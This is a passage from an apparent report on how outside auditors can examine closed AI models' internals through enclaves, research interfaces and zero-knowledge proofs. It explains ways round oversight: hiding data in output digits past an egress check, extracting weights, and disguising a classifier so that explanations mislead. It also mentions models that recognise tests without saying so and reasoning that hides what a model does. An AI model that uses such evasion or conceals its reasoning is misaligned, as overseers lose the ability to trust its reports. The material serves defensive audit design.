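| Differential privacy | 14% | 51–54% |
| MemGuard | 48% | 79–86% |
| TIER | 42% | 58–60% |

Differential privacy stopped the attack but ruined the model, and Sharma and colleagues report that smaller values of ε made training unworkable. The comparison may exaggerate how much differential privacy usually damages a model, because they trained on only 10,000 images and the added noise does less harm with more records. On another data set, which had only two categories, their private model was right 26% of the time, worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with how they trained it.

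TIER reduced accuracy less but made the explanations less faithful. The correlation between the importance an explanation gave to pixels and their actual effect on the model was already weak, at 0.02 to 0.11, and fell to between −0.07 and 0.04. The new explanations generally still looked much like the old ones, so a reader would have little reason to notice the change. Sharma and colleagues didn't report these measures for differential privacy, but Oksuz and colleagues cite Liu's finding that differential privacy can substantially damage both explanations and accuracy.

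MemGuard barely affected the attack because it doesn't change the explanations. Similarly, limiting queries doesn't protect a report that has already leaked. Protecting stored reports requires controlling who can open them and how long the company keeps them.

Differential privacy in training has similar gaps. Its guarantee extends to any explanation computed only from the finished model, but it protects only training records, so someone with the activations could still try to recover a user's prompt. The guarantee also doesn't cover a feature viewer that takes its example texts from the training data.

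## Can outsiders examine internals without receiving the weights?

A company can avoid many of these leaks by keeping the activations on protected machines and letting outsiders take away only the result of an analysis. The outsiders might work in a guarded room at the company, send their code through a research interface, or use a secure enclave, which runs their tests on the weights without revealing the tests to the company or the weights to the outsiders.

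### Guarded rooms and research interfaces

A visitor can study the model on the company's computers in a guarded room and leave with notes that the company has checked. This suits exploratory work, because a visitor who notices something odd can follow it up at once. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has placed a tester inside Anthropic. The notes can't hold a large model's weights, though they could describe a valuable training technique.

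Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred option but say it is currently unfeasible. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that lengthy legal agreements and the need for a secure building are among the reasons outside research is hard to scale. Working on-site also doesn't stop the company from recording the visitor's test questions, or prove that the model being tested is the one customers use.

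Outsiders can use a research interface to send code to the model and get back the results. One example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service. A researcher might write a short program that runs "The keys to the cabinet" through a model, takes the vector for "cabinet" after layer 40, applies a probe and returns the score. NDIF runs the program on the server that holds the weights, so the researcher receives only the score, not the 8,192 numbers in the vector.

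In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) propose that American companies offer the same kind of access to closed models. The owner would keep the weights, monitor what researchers do and limit how much they download. Bau directs NDIF, so he has an interest in the proposal. NDIF's experience is with open models, whose weights anyone can already download, so it hasn't had to protect secret weights from a determined attacker.

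A download limit helps. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, researchers limited to 100 megabytes a day would need about 27 years to download that much data. But useful interfaces also let researchers change activations, which makes the weights easier to steal. Take the small layer from earlier, with the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). If a program replaces the layer's input with (1, 0), the output is (2, −1), which is the first column of the weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second column, so the program has copied the layer without opening the file that contains it. Shi and Fu's attack on feed-forward steps also relied on choosing a layer's input. An owner who offers this access therefore has to restrict the changes researchers can make, as well as forbid them to read the weights.

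Beers and Toner describe a simpler interface that a company used with real secrets. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendation algorithm on a server running PySyft, software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined. The company gave outside researchers invented data with the same structure so they could write their code, then reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. However, they studied records of the algorithm's recommendations, not its internals.

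### What attestation proves

Under both arrangements, the company can still read everything on the machine. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to prevent that.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclave hardware works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, adds that the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, then encrypts it again before writing it back to memory.

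Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the data to someone else, so users need to know which program is running. Users can check this through attestation. As each piece of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and a random number the user has just supplied. The random number shows that the report is new, because an old report would contain a different number.

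The user then compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. Independent programmers must be able to rebuild the software from its source code and get an identical copy. Otherwise, the user learns that some fixed program is running but not what it does. If the fingerprints match, the user sends the data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

Trask and colleagues think that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat these protections. Users still have to trust the manufacturer's low-level software, which is closed-source. The security company Census Labs, which tested attestation tools from Intel and NVIDIA, also objected that outsiders can't verify some of the firmware and that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors.

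### An evaluation inside an enclave

Suppose an auditor wants to test a closed model with 1,000 secret prompts and a probe for deception. The procedure below follows Trask and colleagues' steps and adds an egress check, which controls what leaves the enclave. The check comes from *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

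1. The company supplies a mock model with the same interface as the real one but invented weights. The auditor writes the analysis using the mock model, and both sides read and approve the code.
2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both sides request an attestation report and check the signature, the random number and the fingerprints.
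4. The company sends the weights, and the auditor sends the prompts and the probe. Everything travels encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the model on each prompt, applies the probe to the activations and records 1,000 scores.
6. The egress check compares the results with the agreed format. It might let through 1,000 scores with two decimal places and block anything else.
7. The enclave sends the scores to the agreed recipients, deletes its contents and shuts down.

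Step 6 rounds the scores to two decimal places because a dishonest program could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits. A score stored as a 32-bit number can carry 32 bits of hidden data. Rounding leaves only 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00, so each score can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. This lowers the maximum leak from 1,000 scores from 4,000 bytes to about 830.

Step 1 is difficult if the code is secret too. The company may not want to show how it runs its model, and the auditor may have a method to protect. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two matrices but not opening a network connection. This prevents hidden code from sending data out directly, but the code could still write a message into the approved result, so the egress check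 is still necessary.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines the enclave and the egress check with an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of tools for taking measurements inside a model without revealing its raw parameters. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production. The instrumentation is a design that still has to be built and validated, and without it an enclave gives auditors little more than the model's outputs. The paper proposes three ways to host such a system, which differ in whom the parties have to trust, and recommends a pilot facility.

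A similar design comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. As McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe it, auditors would be able to do four things:

- save activations
- steer the model by altering its activations
- see which "experts" handle each token, in models that send different tokens to different sub-networks
- compute gradients with respect to the input.

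Steering and gradients would need the tightest limits, because both can help an attacker recover weights.

### Three trials

None of the trials so far has let an auditor read the activations of a model whose weights were really secret.

| Trial | Model | What the evaluator could study | Were the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Outputs | No |
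| Google DeepMind with outside evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Outputs | Yes |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Activations | No |

The 2024 trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret tests. Both sides approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran the model on the questions. Anthropic's staff could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The institute's researcher couldn't read the weights but could see the whole architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real audit.

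With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Beers and Toner say that the evaluation ran in "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave, which is true but misleading about where the time went.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the second trial, in which both sides had something to protect, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. These prompts came from the reserve of the AILuminate benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's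 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

The evaluators got a stronger guarantee than a promise not to keep logs, but they still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. Intel and NVIDIA supplied the chips, but Google controlled several of the other parts that were supposed to keep the prompts secret from it. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemini used proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't fully inspect or restrict to an approved list. AVERI knew about this code and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild individual versions of the operating system and get identical copies.

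The trial was also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single NVIDIA processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of those processors just to hold them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that attestation from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a model that runs on many.

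Pour Demain's trial came closer to that scale. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, across eight processors and saved activations with an open-source tool called vLLM-Lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that running in enclaves made this 33% to 38% slower. They work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, though the figures don't flatter its product. Few public figures are available for comparison. When Tinfoil (2026) looked for measurements of enclaves spanning several of NVIDIA's previous-generation processors, it found only one paper, which used emulated drivers.

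Most of the slowdown comes from sending instructions to the graphics processors one at a time. The CPU sends these instructions, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The replay skips the code that vLLM-Lens uses to copy activations, so vLLM-Lens turns the recording off and sends each instruction separately. In an enclave, the machine has to encrypt traffic between the CPU and the graphics processors, which delays every instruction. If a token takes 500 instructions and encryption adds 3 microseconds to each, the added delay is 1.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 3 microseconds for a single instruction.

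Tinfoil's timings support this explanation. They seem to come from a smaller test on another model, with the corresponding percentages for GLM-5.1 given separately.

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Separate instructions, no capture | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
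| Separate instructions, activations captured | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Sending instructions separately accounts for nearly all of the slowdown, even when the software captures nothing. The percentages also leave out a larger delay. Capturing activations in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as running the model normally outside one, mainly because sending instructions separately is slow both inside and outside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording on for layers that the auditor isn't studying, but nobody had built this yet. Even without it, an auditor with a few thousand prompts could probably tolerate the delay.

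The trial showed that existing tools can read a very large model's activations inside an enclave. But *vLLM-Lens* handles only the residual stream, so it covers a small part of what auditors might want to do. GLM-5.1's weights are also public, so nobody had a reason to steal them during the trial.

### Attacks on enclaves

Attackers would have a reason to look for flaws in a system used to evaluate a secret model. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's pre-launch audit of enclaves that Meta had built to summarise WhatsApp users' messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have got around the system's privacy protections.

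Several flaws were in the attestation itself. The system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so an insider could have made it run malicious code while the report still looked valid. It also relied on the firmware to report its own security updates accurately. Its reports contained no random number from the user, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have replayed its report indefinitely from a fake server.

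Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults lay in how Meta had used the enclaves rather than in the basic idea, and expects the same faults in other systems. An AI company's enclave would contain more unusual software than one built to summarise messages, particularly if it had to support steering and activation capture.

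Researchers have published physical attacks on the chips behind both AMD's and Intel's enclaves, and Trail of Bits says that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced ones. Meta responded with extra controls on which processors the system would trust. In an audit, the risk depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the company hosts the enclave, the privacy of the auditor's prompts depends on the company's staff not tampering with the hardware. If a third party hosts it, the weights are at risk as well.

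Other attacks use side channels, which are clues that a computation gives off as it runs, such as its timing. Encrypting memory doesn't hide how long a calculation takes, so the method Ellis and colleagues used to estimate a model's depth from its response times might also work on an enclave, if the auditor can time the responses. Trask and colleagues warned in their account of the 2024 trial that large clusters would create new leaks of this kind, because the timing of messages between processors could reveal how the model works.

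*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates enclaves for evaluation as moderately feasible and says they still need one to four years of development. According to the paper, it is uncertain how well current versions would resist a determined attacker, and new chips may be necessary. This matters most when the attacker is a state. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on enclaves with Anthropic, presents them as one part of a system for protecting weights, which implies keeping the other protections in place.

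### Small results add up

Even a perfect enclave releases results, and a series of harmless results can give away a secret. Suppose an audit uses real conversations, and the rules allow only average probe scores. An auditor asks for the average over 100 conversations and gets 0.3000, then leaves one conversation out and gets 0.2939. The missing conversation's score must be

100 × 0.3000 − 99 × 0.2939 ≈ 0.90

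The auditor now has one person's score, though each answer followed the rules. Rounding to two decimal places would spoil this calculation, but someone who repeated it with many different groups would gradually recover some of the lost precision.

The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose the auditor can choose what enters a layer, and each query may return only one number. One matrix in the earlier model has 8,192², or about 67 million, weights. At one query per second, copying it would take just over two years. With 100 queries running at once, copying the matrix would take eight days, and copying all 64 billion weights at the same rate would take about 20 years.

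The egress check therefore has to keep a running total of what it releases to each auditor and to any others who might pool their results. Differential privacy provides a way to do this for personal records. If ten results each have an ε of 0.1, their combined ε is at most 1. For the weights, the company can limit the total number of bits released.

Such a limit doesn't protect small secrets, like the width of a model's vectors, because a limit low enough to hide them would also block almost any useful finding. So someone has to read the proposed analysis and judge what it could reveal about the model's design.

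### The slow work of approval

In the 2024 trial, people needed about 27 minutes to agree on a simple test of a public model. Real audits would involve longer code, more lawyers and participants who are not all on the same call. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still identified legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs.

Delays particularly harm research on internals because one result often determines the next question. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature will want to check which prompts activate it, try suppressing it, and then look at neighbouring features. If 50 such analyses each needed 27 minutes of joint review, the reviews alone would take more than 22 hours. This is less of a problem in a guarded room, where the visitor can ask a supervisor and carry on.

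A standard interface could shorten the process. The two sides could once approve a fixed set of operations, such as "apply this kind of probe to any layer and return rounded scores", and the auditor could then combine them freely. The egress check would have to catch combinations that nobody foresaw.

No interface helps if the company refuses to take part. Beers and Toner note that in every OpenMined deployment up to 2025, the owner could reject any question. They argue that since secrecy is no longer a conclusive reason to refuse, the law should support important research that owners would rather decline.

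### An AI auditor in the enclave

A language model could do some of the reviewing inside the enclave. The two sides would sign a plan that fixes what goes in, what the language model is asked and what may come out. Each side would send its private material to the enclave, where the language model would read all of it. An ordinary program would check that the answer, which could be as short as "yes" or "no", matches the agreed format before releasing it.

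For example, an AI auditor could examine feature lists and steering results from a closed model and report only whether they show that the model recognises tests. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, even if the auditor misbehaves. At one answer a week, the company would disclose no more than 52 bits a year. Programmers have built a prototype of such a system. It runs example plans in a real enclave but doesn't analyse model internals.

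Both sides have to trust the AI auditor. A secret model might leak information through its answer, for instance by answering "yes" whenever it detected a particular training technique. An open-weight model is easier to inspect, but a dishonest company could experiment on its own copy until it found text that reliably tricked the auditor into a favourable answer. The enclave wouldn't prevent this, because attestation shows which program ran but doesn't show whether it was tricked.

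The auditor can also make honest mistakes. In the prototype's design, a wrongly accused company can submit further evidence to the enclave, and a public log records each appeal so outsiders can see if a company keeps appealing until it succeeds. Appeals correct only false alarms, because a company has no reason to challenge a finding that wrongly clears it. Missed problems may be common, as they were for the automated investigator in *AuditBench*.

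A company could also give the auditor misleading material. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to make this harder in a related setting. Devices on the network record what a company's computers do, and the outside verifier receives signed hashes of those records. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the company must enter them into a secure environment that produces a report in an agreed format. If the company has altered a record, it won't match the hash the verifier received.

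The human auditor still has to choose the questions, and a one-bit answer gives little idea of what to ask next. A paragraph would be more useful, but it could also contain about 10,000 hidden bits, and the auditor would have no activations to check it against. A human auditor could instead explore inside the company first, turn the most important questions into fixed checks that run in an enclave, and return from time to time to see whether those checks still cover the systems the company uses.

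## How can a reader check that a summary describes the real model?

Most readers of a summary of a model's internals had no part in making it. They get a feature list or a few paragraphs, and have to trust the company about which model these describe and how the company produced them.

A summary may no longer be true if the provider has changed the model since the analysis. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a provider can make to a hosted model without customers seeing them, such as storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers or using a cheaper system prompt (the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's text).

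The company may also have picked favourable prompts. Anthropic's researchers said they drew their published attribution graphs from the quarter of prompts where the method had worked. A reader who didn't know this might think the method nearly always works. If the reader had chosen ten prompts at random, the method would have had about a one in a million chance (0.25¹⁰) of working on all ten.

### An explanation built to mislead

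A company can also build a model whose explanations look innocent. LIME, one of the explanation tools described earlier, makes many altered copies of a person's record and gets the model's decision on each. It then fits a weighted sum to those decisions, and the sum's weights serve as the explanation. Many of the copies don't look like real people; one might describe a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job.

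In 2020, Slack and others used this weakness to disguise a classifier that judged real criminal defendants by race but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. Because LIME learned mostly from artificial records, its explanations tended to point to the harmless rule. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment among several showing that such manipulation is feasible in realistic settings. It notes that a bank has a motive to manipulate explanations, since a customer could use an honest one to prove discrimination in court.

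Another method is to train the model to produce good explanations. The developer adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = prediction error + λ|e|

Here e is the weight the explanation gives to a feature such as the applicant's sex, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two models make equally biased decisions and both have an error of 0.10, but e is 0.60 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With λ = 1, their losses are 0.70 and 0.15, so training favours the second model, whose explanation shows less of its bias.

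### Committing to a model

A cryptographic commitment holds a company to one set of weights. The company combines the weights with a secret random number, computes a hash (the short fingerprint used in attestation) and publishes it. If a court later obtains the weights and the random number, it can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one.

A good commitment is binding, meaning that the company can't find other weights with the same fingerprint, and hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the fingerprint. Hiding requires the random number. If a company published the hash of "version A" or "version B" without a random number, anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matched.

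The commitment should cover more than the weights. Song's version also includes the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for picking each token. Even then, the fingerprint doesn't show that the company used the committed model for a particular summary; showing that requires a proof about the weights that keeps them secret.

### Proving a calculation on hidden numbers

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly on hidden numbers, while revealing nothing about them beyond the result. A small example captures the idea, though it leaves out most of the machinery. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

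y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and keeps the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 secret. It picks a random number for each weight, r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 4, and publishes two commitments, keeping only the remainder after division by 23:

Cᵢ = 2^(wᵢ) · 3^(rᵢ)

This gives C₁ = 6 and C₂ = 4. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the lender announces a score of 8, along with r = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ = 13. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so an honest score must satisfy

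2^y · 3^r = C₁^(x₁) · C₂^(x₂)

Both sides leave a remainder of 4. If the lender claimed a score of 9, the left side would leave 8 and the applicant would notice. The lender could cheat by finding another r that made the sides match. With numbers this small, it would need only a few tries, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. The commitments don't reveal the weights, because for every possible w₁ there is an r₁ that produces 6.

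A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the published score, but it doesn't make the score safe to publish, because the score itself carries information about the model, as results from an enclave do.

### ExpProof

ExpProof applies these tools to LIME. A bank commits to its model's weights and makes the architecture public. Each customer then gets a decision, an explanation and a proof that the explanation came from the committed weights by the agreed procedure. The proof has to cover three steps:

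1. Making the altered copies. The bank commits to one random number before the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the copies. The bank therefore can't try many sets of copies and keep the most flattering.
2. Running the model on each copy. The experiments used 300 copies.
3. Fitting the weighted sum. Repeating the whole fit inside the proof would be slow, so the bank supplies a value that the lowest possible error provably can't go below. If its own fit has an error of 5.02 and this value is 5.00, the fit is within 0.02 of the best.

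Yadav and colleagues tested random forests of five or six decision trees, and neural networks with two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights. Proofs for the networks took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and about 0.12 seconds to check. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the researchers rounded the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%.

If every altered copy of a record gets the same decision as the original, LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. A variant called BorderLIME first searches for a nearby record with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. BorderLIME's proofs took 4.85 minutes to produce and 0.30 seconds to check.

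### Proofs for large language models

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove a single pass.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one high-end processor proves about 110 tokens per second, and checking a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proofs hide the weights but not the architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar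 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes might reveal information about the weights.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a typical audit transcript. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers longer texts with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. On one processor, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove 16,384. At that rate, the earlier audit of 1,000 transcripts with 10,000 tokens each would take less than five days. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, and recommends the system only for open-weight models.

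Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, and FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times the processor time of ordinary software. Both also run their proofs on a whole-number version of the model rather than the usual one. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. A mismatch between a reply and the whole-number version is therefore not evidence that a provider swapped the model.

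A company could serve the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg built software that does this, and with 32 conversations at once it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version. Song would instead leave the served model unchanged and check random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. If at least half of the calculations are wrong, the chance that ten samples all miss the errors is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. By default, however, Song's system tolerates errors in up to half of the calculations. Its proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried sampled proofs on a model with 70 billion weights, but only in a single run.

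These systems prove only where a reply came from, but it seems possible to extend them to prove that a summary of the model's internals is correct. A probe would add very little computation. A sparse autoencoder with a million features, applied to one layer of the earlier model, would multiply each activation vector by about 8.2 billion numbers, an eighth as many as the model's own 64 billion weights. A verbalizer would take more computation, because the company would have to prove the computation of hundreds of tokens from a second language model for each description. The summary would also describe a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless the company served them the whole-number version.

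### Attestable Audits

Secure enclaves avoid most of this overhead by relying on hardware instead of mathematics. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves for *Attestable Audits* (2025). As in the trials described earlier, an enclave runs the auditor's tests on the company's model. It then publishes a signed record of the result and hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When customers later use the model in another enclave, they get a similar record linking each reply to the audited model and its score.

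The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each because the enclave had little memory. The enclave also had no graphics processor, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much, but their prices show that this figure is for running without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The 2026 trials used enclaves with graphics processors, which removes most of this penalty.

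| System | Model tested | What a reader can check | Speed | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | 500 to 700 weights | An explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes each | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | A token or a reply | 110 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | A reply | 44 tokens per second | Not after many proofs |
| Attestable Audits | 8 billion weights | A test score | 1.84 tokens per second | Yes, if the hardware is sound |

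Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%. The enclave can certify that the compressed version came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike.

Readers have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which record to believe. This makes it harder to present a false result as real, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose them.

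### What a valid proof leaves open

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar system designed for agencies that score funding applications with a secret model. Bicakci stresses that attestation can show that the right model scored an unaltered application using the right rules, but not that the score was fair.

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. A company could prove that the earlier two-number summary explains 99% of the variance, even though that summary omits everything the model uses to choose the verb. It could prove that a verbalizer wrote a particular sentence, even if the sentence is false. It could also prove which features were active and then give them misleading names, because people write the names and the proof covers only the calculation.

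ExpProof would stop a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but it might not stop the trick that Slack and others used. A separate detector for artificial records could show up in the public architecture, but a network might instead learn during training to treat those records differently, and the proof would then be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to give innocent explanations would pass, and that preventing this requires a proof of how the bank trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards such proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. Its largest test took about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, which is far less text than a full training run uses.

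A company could also prove the result of a faithfulness test. Yadav and colleagues measured how often an explanation and its model agreed on 1,000 artificial records near the original. The disguised classifier could do well on that test because it follows the harmless rule on artificial records, but a test on real records would expose it. The proof would be valid for either test, so readers still depend on someone choosing the right one.

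### Repeating the analysis

A second team with access to the model can make those choices again, picking its own prompts, training its own autoencoder and writing its own labels. Suppose a company reports that suppressing one feature stops its model from recognising tests. If the second team gets the same effect with different prompts and tools, the finding probably doesn't depend on the first team's choices. If the second team doesn't get the same effect, a commitment prevents the company from claiming that the teams studied different versions.

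Repeating an experiment with small variations can also show how far its result extends. For instance, Anthropic's experiment with odd and even numbers was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A proof that the original run was genuine would not have revealed that sensitivity.

The teams should compare predictions rather than feature lists, because the lists can differ widely between training runs, as they did for the Gemma transcoders. Two honest teams with different lists could still agree on the effect of suppressing a particular pattern.

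A second team adds more when its methods differ from the first team's. In *AuditBench*, the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs. If two teams each missed it that often and their misses were unrelated, both would miss it about 18% of the time. If both used the same tool and tended to miss the same things, the figure could stay close to 42%. Running the same program again in another enclave would add even less, because it would repeat any mistake in the program.

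## What do developers disclose, and what do auditors and laws ask for?

Another team can repeat an analysis only if the company gives it access, and companies mostly publish selected findings instead. In 2024, OpenAI tried an early compromise by putting a viewer online for features that a sparse autoencoder had found in GPT-4. The viewer covered a limited set of features and showed passages that activated each one, taken from public text rather than OpenAI's own training data.

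This kept the weights and training data private while letting readers judge whether a feature's passages had something in common. Readers could not test whether GPT-4 used the feature in its answers. Public text can also make a feature look narrower than it is. If a feature responds to both court judgments and private messages about divorce, readers might take it for a feature about legal language, because public text contains many judgments and few such messages.

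### What companies report now

Companies have since published more results about their models' internals, often as percentages. For example, Anthropic used probes and a verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't write that down. Outsiders can't recalculate this estimate without the model's activations.

Other disclosures concern written reasoning, which outsiders often rely on when they can't see activations. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic reported that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on a model's scratchpad reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, even if it doesn't match how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra is much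 better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning. Both findings make written reasoning weaker evidence of what a model is doing and strengthen the case for looking at activations.

Companies tell some evaluators more than they tell the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about what their models can do, how the companies use them internally and how they monitor them. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, but the public version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

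Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible", so all three leave open how much outsiders will see.

### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign under the EU's AI Act, also uses the word "appropriate". It says that appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but doesn't list what evaluators should get in each case. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap.

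| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read answers and written reasoning, and test versions without safety training | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks tokens and see token probabilities | State of the art | Large increases in ability |
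| AL3 | Also read all activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tune with their own loss function | More innovative | Releases that depend on the evaluation's result |

The paper presents its matching of the levels to the Code as an interpretation that is likely to change as practice does. It puts activations in AL3 because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model. It describes AL2 as clearly within companies' reach.

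Higher levels also come with more information about training data, tools and the company's own test results. This information can't replace access to the model. An evaluator who had the whole training set could still miss a backdoor that would be much easier to find with white-box access.

Evaluators also need enough time to use what they receive. Every level allows at least 20 working days, which the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but probably not to train a probe, check it and follow up a surprising result.

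### Weighing access against risk

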